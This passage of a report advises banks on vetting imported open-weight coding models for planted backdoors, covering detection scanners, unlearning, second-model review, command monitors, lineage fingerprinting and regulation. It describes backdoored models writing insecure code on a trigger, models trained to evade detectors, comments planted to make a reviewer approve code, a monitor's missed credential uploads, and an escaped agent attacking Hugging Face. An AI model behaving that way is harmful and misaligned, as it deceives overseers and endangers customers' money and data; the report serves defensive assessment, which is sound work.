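DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, is about 48 times the size of the largest model in the table.

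The two methods that need a clean earlier version would fail here because there isn't one. A developer may publish the base model from which it made its assistant, but if the base already contains the backdoor, comparing the two won't reveal it. These methods are better suited to checking whether somebody tampered with a model after its release. For example, a bank that buys a modified Qwen model from another company could compare it with Alibaba's original to look for a trigger that the other company added.

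Activation-matched fine-tuning is more promising, since the clean model can come from a different developer. It might also work for subtle flaws, because it measures how the suspect model processes a prompt rather than its output. But the score could miss a backdoor that only becomes active deep into a long program. Haselhorst and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), and DeepSeek-R1 is both. The bank would have to find a large model that it trusts and pay to retrain it.

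Microsoft's scanner fits a bank's situation best, because it needs no clean version of the model and no retraining. Its main weakness here is that it relies on the model reproducing poisoned examples it has memorised. A developer who planted a backdoor early could hide a few examples among trillions of tokens and then keep training for months, so the model might not reproduce them. Even in a fine-tuned model, Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors. A bank's name would also be harder to pick out as a trigger than a strange string, since it appears in clean training text too. Researchers could test the memorisation problem fairly cheaply by scanning small models poisoned during their original training, like those of Hu and colleagues.

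A developer who knows which detector buyers use may also train the model to evade it.

A bank should therefore treat a clean scan as weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. A scan that suggests a trigger is much more useful, because the bank can run the same prompts with and without the trigger and see whether the code gets worse.

### Removing a backdoor

If a scan is inconclusive, a bank might try to remove any backdoor by retraining the model. The simplest method, fine-tuning on clean data, did almost nothing in Khilar's experiments. After one pass through the clean examples, 17 backdoored models still misbehaved on an average of 99 percent of triggered prompts. As with safety training, the examples didn't contain the trigger, so they did little to correct the behaviour it set off.

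Model mixing averages the suspect's weights with those of a clean version:

W(mixed) = a × W(suspect) + (1 − a) × W(clean)

With a = 0.5, the mixture keeps half of the difference between the two versions, including half of any useful training, so developers usually fine-tune it afterwards. Khilar cites a 2022 method of this kind for BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The method also reset the stored word entries that fine-tuning had changed unusually strongly, and the entries for trigger words stood out clearly on this measure. But if both versions got the backdoor from the same earlier model, averaging them leaves it in place.

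Targeted unlearning works much better when the trigger is known. Shen and colleagues added the recovered triggers to coding requests, paired them with secure answers and retrained the model. The share of vulnerable answers with the real trigger fell from 53.64 percent to zero, and the model's coding benchmark scores didn't drop. When they used triggers found by a standard search method, the share fell only to 36.36 percent. The published rates all match whole numbers out of 110, so the zero probably means no vulnerable answers in 110 attempts, and the true rate could still be almost 3 percent.

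The researchers retrained on a mixture that included the original poisoned data, so a bank couldn't copy the procedure exactly, but it could write its own secure examples containing the trigger.

Khilar also tried editing the weights so that the early layers no longer responded to the recovered token. This cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100 to 14 percent across 17 models. In a comparison on six other trigger phrases, deleting the token from every prompt worked slightly better than the edit, leaving a success rate of 5 percent instead of 10, and didn't reduce accuracy. If the trigger were the bank's own name, the equivalent would be to replace the name with a neutral placeholder before the prompt reaches the model.

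Latent adversarial training doesn't require knowing the trigger. It disturbs the model's activations until the model misbehaves, rather than searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Matsuoka reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested, but this doesn't establish that it would remove an unknown backdoor from a frontier model.

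### Why a symptom can vanish while the backdoor remains

If a bank finds fewer flaws after retraining a model, it has learned only about the prompts it tested. Hirundo's modified Qwen3-Coder, for example, wrote safer code for some customers, but those tests couldn't show how it would respond to a trigger they didn't include. Retraining can also hide a backdoor from testers, as it did when adversarial training made some backdoored models recognise their triggers more precisely.

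Signs of a backdoor inside a model can be just as misleading. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it. A bank that disabled the feature it had used for detection could therefore leave the backdoor in place and lose that way of detecting it.

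Khilar also found that traces of a trigger in the weights don't reliably show whether the backdoor works. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value erased the trace that had revealed the trigger, but the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the weights still pointed to the trigger.

A laboratory that planted a backdoor can check a repair by trying the trigger again. A bank can't do this unless it has found the trigger. Even if it removes that trigger and confirms that it no longer works, whoever planted it may have planted others. It would be safer to stop using the model than to repair it.

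## What protects a firm when testing cannot clear a model?

A firm can treat the model's code like code from an unknown contractor by inspecting it, attacking it, running it where it can do little damage, and recording where it came from. A bank should do this with American models too, because models from every country write a lot of insecure code even without a trigger.

### Flaws in ordinary generated code

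DryRun Security, which sells code-review software, asked three American coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini) to build a web app for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game. The agents submitted each feature as a pull request, a proposed change that a team reviews before adding it to the program. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one flaw.

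DryRun found the flaws with its own product, so it has an interest in a high count. Its total of 143 issues is also well above the 53 it found in its final scans of the finished programs. But some of the flaws are hard to dispute. In the racing game, all three agents wrote a sound login check but failed to connect it to the channel that carried live play.

Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding training and software, tested more than 30 models and found between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code. Its *New SCW AI Trust Index findings show vague prompts are unreliable* compares this with about 0.08 for code people wrote without AI, though that figure comes from a Stanford study that used a different method. In an earlier round of 16 models, reported in the company's *AI Trust Index*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder ranked second to last, ahead of only OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. That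 round relied on static scanners, so it probably missed many cases where the code lacked a needed check.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two American and four Chinese models by attacking the programs they wrote. The 450 tasks came from 150 real vulnerabilities, and the instructions never mentioned security. Depending on the model, 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the programs worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of programs that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 25.1 percent, and the other five models ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, and a Qwen model helped write the tests, although it ranked in the middle. The researchers favoured difficult cases, so these rates don't describe everyday code.

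The measured rate of vulnerabilities in AI-generated code depends heavily on the task and the method. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven American and European models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8 percent of their answers on average, with no model below 48 percent. A survey of public code, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), found a detectable weakness in 12.1 percent of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools.

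A planted flaw is more dangerous than an accidental one because someone may already know where it is. But a test that sends a payment message with an empty signature will expose a missing signature check, whether it was left out deliberately or by accident.

Better instructions help reduce accidental flaws. Secure Code Warrior, which has its own set of security rules, found that detailed rules cut measured risk by up to 70 percent, while vague instructions did little. Similarly, in Hirundo's experiment, a general instruction to write secure code did not make Qwen3-Coder's programs for a US contractor any safer. A bank can't count on rules to stop a backdoor, since the developer could have trained the model to ignore them when the trigger appears.

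### Checks on the file and the code

Data-only file formats and malware scans stop hidden code in the model file, but not a backdoor in its weights. A matching hash doesn't help much either if the hash comes from the wrong publisher. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that third parties quickly publish compressed versions of released models, which many local users then run. Whoever compresses the model can add a backdoor and publish a hash that matches the altered copy. A bank can avoid this by downloading the developer's original and compressing it itself.

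A bank can stop a model's code from loading misspelt or invented packages by allowing installation only from its own store of approved packages. This doesn't protect against flaws in code the model writes itself. Ong and Vikati (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex sometimes used fewer outside packages than Claude but wrote more of its own security code. Other firms haven't spent years using that code and finding its mistakes.

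Static scanners often fail to detect missing protections. Ong and Vikati ran four scanners on the code from 12 agent sessions and got no findings. Yet none of the sessions had produced code that limited repeated requests, and only three had produced code that rejected weak passwords.

Attacking the running program catches flaws that code review misses. Booz Allen Hamilton says the vulnerabilities in its study passed standard code review and failed only under security testing. It also helps separate real flaws from false alarms. The security company Theori built 28 apps with Anthropic and OpenAI models, and its scans returned 8,827 detections. After Theori removed duplicates and built working attacks, 434 remained, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*.

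Testers can still miss a flaw if they don't know what the program should do. The most common type in Theori's study, at 21 percent of findings, let someone overload the server or run up a large bill. To recognise such a flaw, a tester needs to know how much traffic the service should handle, and that information often isn't in the code.

### More code than people can read

A person can review only about 200 lines of code an hour, according to research cited in *From Model to Breach* (2025). At that rate, one reviewer would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to get through the roughly 460,000 lines in Booz Allen's study.

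A bank therefore has to choose which code people read, and its reviewers should concentrate on logins, permissions, payments, cryptography and the scripts that put new software into service. An attacker can guess this list, though, and might train a model to put its flaws elsewhere. Andrew Wesie, Theori's technology chief, thinks firms must automate line-by-line review and have people concentrate on design and likely threats. Theori sells automated testing, so it has an interest in this view, but there is more code than people can read.

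People may also read generated code less critically than they should. In a user study summarised by *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, but more often believed their code was safe. Pallakonda and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents. Users may check every command at first, but after a run of good results they let the software approve commands automatically.

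Even a careful review can come too late, because developers often run new code straight away to see whether it works, and an agent may run it without asking. If the code is designed to steal files, it can do so before anyone reviews the pull request.

### Limits on what the code can reach

The bank can reduce this danger by giving developers and agents isolated machines that hold no customer data, have no connection to the payment systems and are reset to a clean state after each task. Malicious code running there can steal or damage little. Insecure code does no harm there either, but the flaw is still in the program when the bank puts it into service.

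Blocking outbound connections to all but a short list of approved addresses stops payloads that send data out or fetch further instructions. It would have stopped the download in Hu and colleagues' experiment, unless the attacker's server was on the list. SilentCall's hidden upload is harder to block because it went to Amazon's cloud storage, which many firms use. A rule that allowed the whole service would have let the upload through, so a bank should allow only its own storage accounts. Network rules can't stop an agent from deleting files on its own machine.

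Limited credentials reduce the damage from a leak. SilentCall uploaded the machine's environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords and access keys. If the only key there opens a test database and expires within an hour, the thief gains little. But limited credentials don't stop an agent from sabotaging the code it is working on, because it needs permission to change that code. The bank can require a person to approve every change before it goes into the main program, although this gives reviewers more work.

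### Review by a second model

A model can often spot a mistake that it would make itself. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that models can recognise secure coding principles and still fail to apply them when writing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents asked to review their own vulnerable code identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average.

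These agents had no known backdoor. If the bank's name triggers a model to write flawed code, it may also cause the model to miss flaws during a review. A model from another developer is less likely to respond to the same trigger.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds more errors. The test used 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7 percent.

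Song also found that two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from two different ones. A cheap outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and even the mixed pair missed more than 40 percent of the errors.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. If the reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

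m₁m₂ + ρ√( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) )

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, 9 percent of flaws get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5 percent do.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learn from much of the same public text and code. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for automation scripts. Of the 17 kinds of vulnerability they found, 14 appeared in code from at least two of the products. The study did not measure what models miss in review,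 but a model that has learned an insecure practice as normal may not flag it in someone else's code.

A reviewer derived from the suspect model is a more serious problem, because it could have inherited the model's backdoor. For example, the American company Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, so a bank that used Composer 2 to check Kimi K2.5's code would be checking the model with its own derivative. Banks should therefore check which base model a reviewer was built on, as well as which company sells it.

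The reviewer also reads whatever the suspect model wrote, including comments, which could contain instructions to approve the code. Removing comments before the review eliminates one easy place to hide such instructions. Too many false alarms would lead developers to ignore the reviewer. AWS has released 14,822 code samples for testing whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky, and a bank could use them to compare reviewers.

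### Checking an agent's commands before they run

Reviewing code doesn't help when the payload is a command. The monitor from Pallakonda and colleagues checks each command before an agent runs it. They tested it on 3,181 copies of SilentCall's hidden upload and 6,826 legitimate commands.

A small classifier with 66 million weights first rates each command as safe, doubtful or critical. If the rating is critical, a larger model checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justified the command. The table shows the classifier's results alone and with each of three larger models.

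| Monitor | Uploads caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |

These detection rates come from a single payload. The smallest judge let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations the user was asking about credentials for Amazon's storage, so the theft looked like part of the job. The judge's settings also affect the results. In an earlier run with more randomness in the judge's output, detection was lower, at 73 percent, and false alarms were higher, at 29 percent.

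The researchers recommend Qwen3.5-2B as the judge, but it comes from the same family as the models they backdoored. A bank that distrusts Qwen would want a different judge. OpenAI's model flagged fewer legitimate commands, but it runs on outside servers, so parts of the agent's conversations would leave the bank.

False alarms would take up a lot of staff time. If a bank's agents ran 10,000 legitimate commands a day, the monitor would wrongly flag about 173 of them with the Qwen judge and 67 with OpenAI's. Staff who review that many flagged commands every day may start approving them by habit. The monitor also offers little protection against insecure code, because saving a program that lacks a signature check looks like any other edit.

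### Records of which model wrote what

Booz Allen Hamilton warns that code from Chinese models will be "untraceable and unmitigable" once developers build it into finished systems. A bank can keep much of it traceable by storing the model's name, exact version and prompt with every code change. If someone later finds a backdoor in the model, the bank will know from this record which programs to retest and which passwords to replace, though the record doesn't stop any payload.

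The log of which model wrote which code will have gaps if developers paste in code from a chat window, or if a product doesn't disclose which model it uses. Flaws can also spread from one model's code to another's. In tests on real C and C++ programs, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percent lower when similar code already in the program was insecure. An American agent could therefore copy a flaw that a Chinese model had left in the bank's code, and the copy would be logged under the American agent alone. After finding such a flaw, the bank should search all its code for the same pattern, including code logged under other models.

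## How should a bank assess an imported model before using it?

A bank should approve a model for one task at a time and base each decision mainly on how much damage the model could do in that task. Existing rules help only partly, because most are written for statistical models or suppliers under contract, and a freely downloaded model fits neither category.

### Why banks are a special case

A flaw in payment software can cost a bank money within minutes, and the bank often can't recover it once thieves have moved it through other accounts. Banks also hold data that criminals can use for years, such as identity documents and account histories.

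A large bank buys software from hundreds of suppliers, and any of those products may contain a model the bank never chose. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies taking on this risk unknowingly, including through open-source software that relies on Chinese AI.

Supervisors can also ask why a bank approved a system, so the bank needs a written record of its reasons, including what it tried and failed to find out about the model.

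### What the rules require

For 15 years, American banks followed model-risk guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", such as the chance that a borrower will default.

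The guidance doesn't apply to a coding assistant, because a footnote excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators still expect a bank to decide on controls for such tools through its own risk management. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act against unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, adds that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

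Parts of the guidance would still suit an imported model. The bank should normally validate a model before first using it. Independent experts should challenge the model's developers and users, and need enough standing in the bank to force changes. The bank should also understand the design of a vendor's model and the data behind it, which is hard when the training data are private.

American guidance on third-party risk, which the same regulators issued in June 2023, covers business arrangements "by contract or otherwise". It sets out a process of planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. This process fits a free download badly because the bank has nobody to negotiate with, and the developer has no duty to answer questions or report a fault.

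The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is binding law and has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to include audit and exit rights in contracts for important functions. The act defines a technology service as one provided on an ongoing basis, so a one-off download probably falls outside the supplier rules. If a cloud company hosts the model, the rules cover that company's contract, but the host can't tell the bank what the developer put in the training data. The bank must also test its own important systems, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

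In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so language models fit it more easily than they fit the American definition. Under the statement, banks should also satisfy themselves that vendors' models meet the validation standards they apply to their own.

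Singapore's rules fit a downloaded model best. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI (The Business Times, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). Institutions remain accountable for AI "developed, operated, or provided by third parties" (The Straits Times, *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, 2026). The word "developed" seems to cover a model that the bank downloads and runs itself.

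Under the same guidelines, institutions should get sufficient assurance from suppliers and add their own controls where that assurance falls short, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). The developer of a free download gives almost no assurance, so the bank has to rely on its own controls. If these don't reduce the risk to a level the bank accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the model. The rules on oversight, inventories and risk assessment start in October 2027, and those on testing and third-party AI start a year later.

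None of these rules sets out how to test a model for planted behaviour. Singapore's November 2025 draft came closest. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that the draft listed data poisoning among the risks, and Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* says it proposed extra testing where a vendor discloses too little. The American third-party guidance and the EU act treat a foreign supplier's location mainly as a legal matter, such as whether the bank could enforce its contract there. Neither tells banks to reject a model because of its developer's country.

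### Where a model comes from

Developers often build a new model from an existing one. They may fine-tune its weights, merge them with another model's, or train a different model on its answers. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models and datasets it came from.

Many of the Nemotron models published by the American chipmaker Nvidia are built on Alibaba's Qwen. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the technology company Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, lists 46 Nemotron models and their documented origins. Of these, 27 use Qwen's weights, ten use Nvidia's own and nine use Llama's, from Meta. The Qwen group includes a series for writing code. Another Nemotron model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, descends from the work of two Chinese companies, since Nvidia built it from a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek had built from Qwen.

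A model's name is a poor guide to which model it was built on. All nine Llama-based models have "Llama" in their names, as Meta's licence requires, but only one of the 27 Qwen-based models has "Qwen" in its name. Nvidia discloses the connection in its own documentation, which was the source for the list. But a bank that records only a model's name and publisher would file all 27 as American.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether they could still detect Qwen's influence without the documentation. They used Cisco's tool, which compares models' weights, and VAIL's, which compares models' responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, they took the most similar models in a catalogue (15 of 184 for Cisco, and 100 of 1,159 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models.

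| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen's share of similar models, by weights | Qwen's share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation. The Nvidia-based group resembles Qwen more in its behaviour than in its weights. This may be because Nvidia also uses Qwen models to generate training data, though Chang and colleagues say they can't distinguish this from other explanations using their results.

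These averages don't make the method reliable for a single model. In Cisco's comparison, Qwen's share ranged from 7 to 33 percent for individual models in both the Qwen-based and Nvidia-based groups. A bank that got 20 percent for an unfamiliar model couldn't tell which group it belonged to. Chang and colleagues likewise treat a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof of descent. Cisco and VAIL both develop tools for this kind of check, so they have an interest in banks wanting one.

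Fingerprints are still worth having because documentation can be false. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), publishers can edit or remove a model's records, and a model described on its page as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another.

A model's lineage can show how a backdoor could have reached it, but doesn't prove that one did. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which specially built backdoors passed from one model to another that was trained on its answers. If somebody later found a backdoor in Qwen, a bank that knew its models' lineage could list the affected products the same day.

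### What to ask and what to record

Cisco recommends that firms ask vendors for evidence about a model's lineage before deploying it. A bank can use the same form for its questions and its records, which also shows which questions the vendor did not answer.

| Subject | Question for the vendor | Entry in the bank's inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Which model did you start from, and what documents show this? | Each known ancestor, with its version and file hash |
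| Other influences | Which models wrote or graded the training data? | Their names, or a note that the vendor wouldn't say |
| Hosting | Who runs the model, where, and what data leaves the bank? | The operator, the location and the types of data |
| Updates | Who can change the model or switch it off, and with how much notice? | The current version and the date of the last change |
| Inspection | May the bank test the model and publish what it finds? | Tests completed, with dates and untested triggers |
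| Faults | Will you tell us if someone finds a problem in an earlier model? | A contact and a deadline for notice |

The bank supplies other entries itself. Singapore's guidelines call for an inventory that lists each system's approved uses, the training data involved and the people accountable. For an agent, the bank should add every tool and credential the model can use.

Some vendors will refuse to name their base model, perhaps because they regard it as a trade secret. The bank can offer to keep the answer confidential. If a vendor still refuses, the bank should assess the product as though the base model came from the source that worries it most. Otherwise a vendor could get easier treatment by staying silent.

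When a bank downloads a model for free, nobody has to answer these questions, so the bank fills in what it can from the developer's published documents and marks the rest as unknown.

### The assessment in order

The first five steps below require only documents and conversations, so a bank can reject a bad proposal before it spends $100,000 on testing.

1. Origin and lineage. The bank identifies the publisher and every earlier model it can trace, and checks that its copy matches the developer's original.
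2. Form of access. Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, told ITPro that firms should ask where the model runs, who operates it, what data leaves the firm and how updates arrive.
3. Task. The proposal should describe one job in a sentence or two. "Developer productivity" is too vague to assess, whereas "suggesting changes to the mobile app's display code" is specific enough.
4. Privileges. The bank lists the files the model can read, the systems it can change and the network addresses it can reach. It removes any access that the task doesn't need.
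5. Harm if triggered. The assessors assume that the model has a backdoor that works every time, and write down the worst result that the remaining privileges allow. They also estimate how long it would take to notice the damage, and whether the bank could reverse it.
6. Test results. Testers use the harm from step 5 to decide which payloads to look for, and report what their results can't rule out.
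7. Safeguards. For each harm that remains, the bank names the control that should stop it and tests that control. An engineer can imitate a backdoor, for example by adding a flaw to the model's code and checking whether reviewers find it.
8. Exit plan. The bank needs a second model that it has already tested on the same task, and a list of what to retest and which passwords to change if it drops the first.
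9. A named person. One senior manager signs for the remaining risk, and the approval expires after a fixed time or when the model, task or privileges change.

The manager who signs off on the model should run the business that would suffer the loss. The team that wants the model has a reason to play down the risk, and the security team has little to gain from approving anything. If the manager in charge of payments must sign off on the coding assistant, the same person benefits from the savings and is accountable for any damage.

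A bank that depends on a closed American model could want a tested open-weight model in reserve as part of its exit plan. ITPro reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain an attack by an escaped OpenAI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, noted afterwards that the safeguards on leading closed models can also stop defenders from using them to investigate an attack.

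### One model, three tasks

Suppose a US bank downloads DeepSeek V4 Pro from the developer's own page, confirms the hash and runs the model on its own servers. Three departments want to use it. The first two steps have the same results for all three, because the developer is Chinese, no outside company hosts the model and the training data are private.

Suppose a bank's legal department wants an imported model to write short summaries of supplier contracts. The model would run on a machine with no network connection and could only produce text for a lawyer to read. The bank should approve this use. A backdoor might make the model leave out a clause whenever a contract names a certain company, but the bank can test for this with a few hundred pairs of contracts that differ only in the names, and lawyers can check a sample of summaries against the originals.

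Under Singapore's guidelines, basic policies are enough for a similar task, summarising internal meeting notes, because a poor summary is unlikely to do serious harm. They would not be enough if staff decided on loans using only a model's summaries of the applications. MAS expects stricter controls for AI in credit decisions, and a backdoor could lead the bank to reject customers without anyone reading their applications.

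**Code for payment software.** The payments team wants help writing and changing its programs. A backdoor could remove a check, as with the empty signature field, and the flaw could stay in use for years. The bank should run the full set of paired tests on payment tasks. If the results show nothing worrying, it can approve the model for use on isolated development machines, provided that testers attack the finished program and a model from a different lineage reviews it.

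Even then, the bank should keep the model away from the few hundred lines of code that check signatures and handle encryption keys. People can write and review that much code themselves, so the bank loses little by excluding the model.

Suppose the operations team wants to use the imported model as an agent in the live system, where it would find failed payments, then correct and resend them. The agent would need to read customer records and issue payment instructions. If hidden malicious behaviour in the model were triggered, the agent could send money to a thief or copy the customer database within seconds, before anyone reads a log. Broad testing can make this less likely but can't rule it out, so the bank should refuse the request.

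The bank can offer the team a version with fewer privileges. The agent would work on a copy of the failed payments with the customers' names replaced, and propose corrections for an employee to check and send with separate credentials. An American model shouldn't get direct access without similar limits either, since the agent that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reports that MAS has been considering extra checks before financial agents carry out a task, and plans to consult on further guidance for agents in 2027.

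A rough calculation shows why the same weights get three different answers. Let S be what the bank saves each year by using this model instead of the next best choice. Let L be the loss if a backdoor does its worst, and m the chance that the safeguards miss it. The saving equals the expected loss when the yearly chance of an active backdoor is

b = S / (m × L)

The bank should refuse if it thinks the true chance is higher than b. The figures below are invented, and the saving is $100,000 in every case.

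| Task | Loss (L) | Chance that safeguards miss it (m) | Break-even chance (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries | $100,000 | 50% | Over 100% |
| Payment code | $20 million | 20% | 2.5% |
| Agent in the live system | $500 million | 30% | 0.07% |

The summaries would be worth having even if the bank knew that the model had a backdoor. The agent would be worth using only if the chance of a backdoor were below about 1 in 1,500, and no test available to a bank can establish that. In the earlier example, passing a broad test lowered the chance from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent, which is low enough for the payment code but about six times too high for the agent.

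For the payment code, the safeguards matter more than the test. Even an untested model with a 1 percent chance would pass with the safeguards in place, but it would fail without them because m would be 100 percent and the break-even chance would fall to 0.5 percent. For the agent, limiting its privileges is the most effective change. If the bank capped the agent's possible damage at $5 million, the break-even chance would rise to almost 7 percent.

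The formula leaves out ordinary mistakes, which are much more common than backdoors. It also treats a small chance of ruin like any other cost, and a bank should be stricter about a loss that could close it.

### What banks have done

Few banks have said publicly how they use Chinese models. OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it had built about 30 internal tools on open models. It used Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. The same year, the newspaper also reported that HSBC and Standard Chartered were testing DeepSeek's models internally.

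OCBC's uses resemble the first two cases above, and it chose different models for different jobs. These reports describe what the banks used the models for, but not whether anyone tested them for triggers or what the banks would do if a test found one.

Banks have shared more about their general methods. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, worked with MAS on a handbook for managing AI risk, published in March 2026. The handbook includes case studies from the participating institutions, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

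### Insurers, hospitals and defence suppliers

The same nine steps would work in other industries, but step 5 would produce different harms and therefore different decisions.

An insurer moves money more slowly than a bank, and staff can often correct a wrong decision on a claim weeks later. The main danger for an insurer is a model that treats certain customers worse without anyone noticing. In its paired tests, the insurer should therefore vary the claimant's name, address or employer and compare the decisions. The Singapore guidelines also cover insurers, and MAS singles out underwriting for closer attention.

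A hospital should treat summaries for doctors more like the bank's payment code, because a doctor may act within minutes on a summary that omits a drug allergy, and nobody can reverse the injury. It should also refuse any agent that can change a prescription without a person's approval. A hospital may find it harder than a bank to take a suspect system offline, so it needs a paper or manual fallback.

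A defence supplier should be more suspicious than a local insurer, because a foreign intelligence service has more reason to target it. The published tests are also more directly relevant to defence suppliers, since Hirundo's included an American defence contractor. A customer's contract may rule out a Chinese model, including one inside another company's product, so the supplier has to trace the model's origins before considering any test. If the contract allows the model, the supplier could use it on an isolated machine to summarise public documents, but would need a very large saving to justify using it for weapons software.

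## Should a model's country of origin decide whether it may be used?

A model's country of origin should be decisive only for the most dangerous uses. In the American debate, some people want to keep Chinese models out of all sensitive work, some want one set of standards for every model, and others would leave the choice to each firm. A bank can use parts of all three approaches, because the developer's country matters much more for some tasks than for others.

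### What the law bans

American bans so far cover governments and their contractors, not private firms in general. The strictest is Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy. It bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or anyone in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use these tools either, though the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research. A bank with a Pentagon contract would therefore have to check its models. Another section orders the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according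 to the legislative tracker Legis1.

That act was still the latest in force in mid-October 2026. The House passed its 2027 bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed the week before, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's text was still a committee version on 15 October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the House's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

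The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the prohibition to every federal agency. Around the end of July 2026, Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* listed a deepfake law as the only AI bill the current Congress had passed, so the act was not yet law. Virginia, Texas and New York have their own bans for state government devices.

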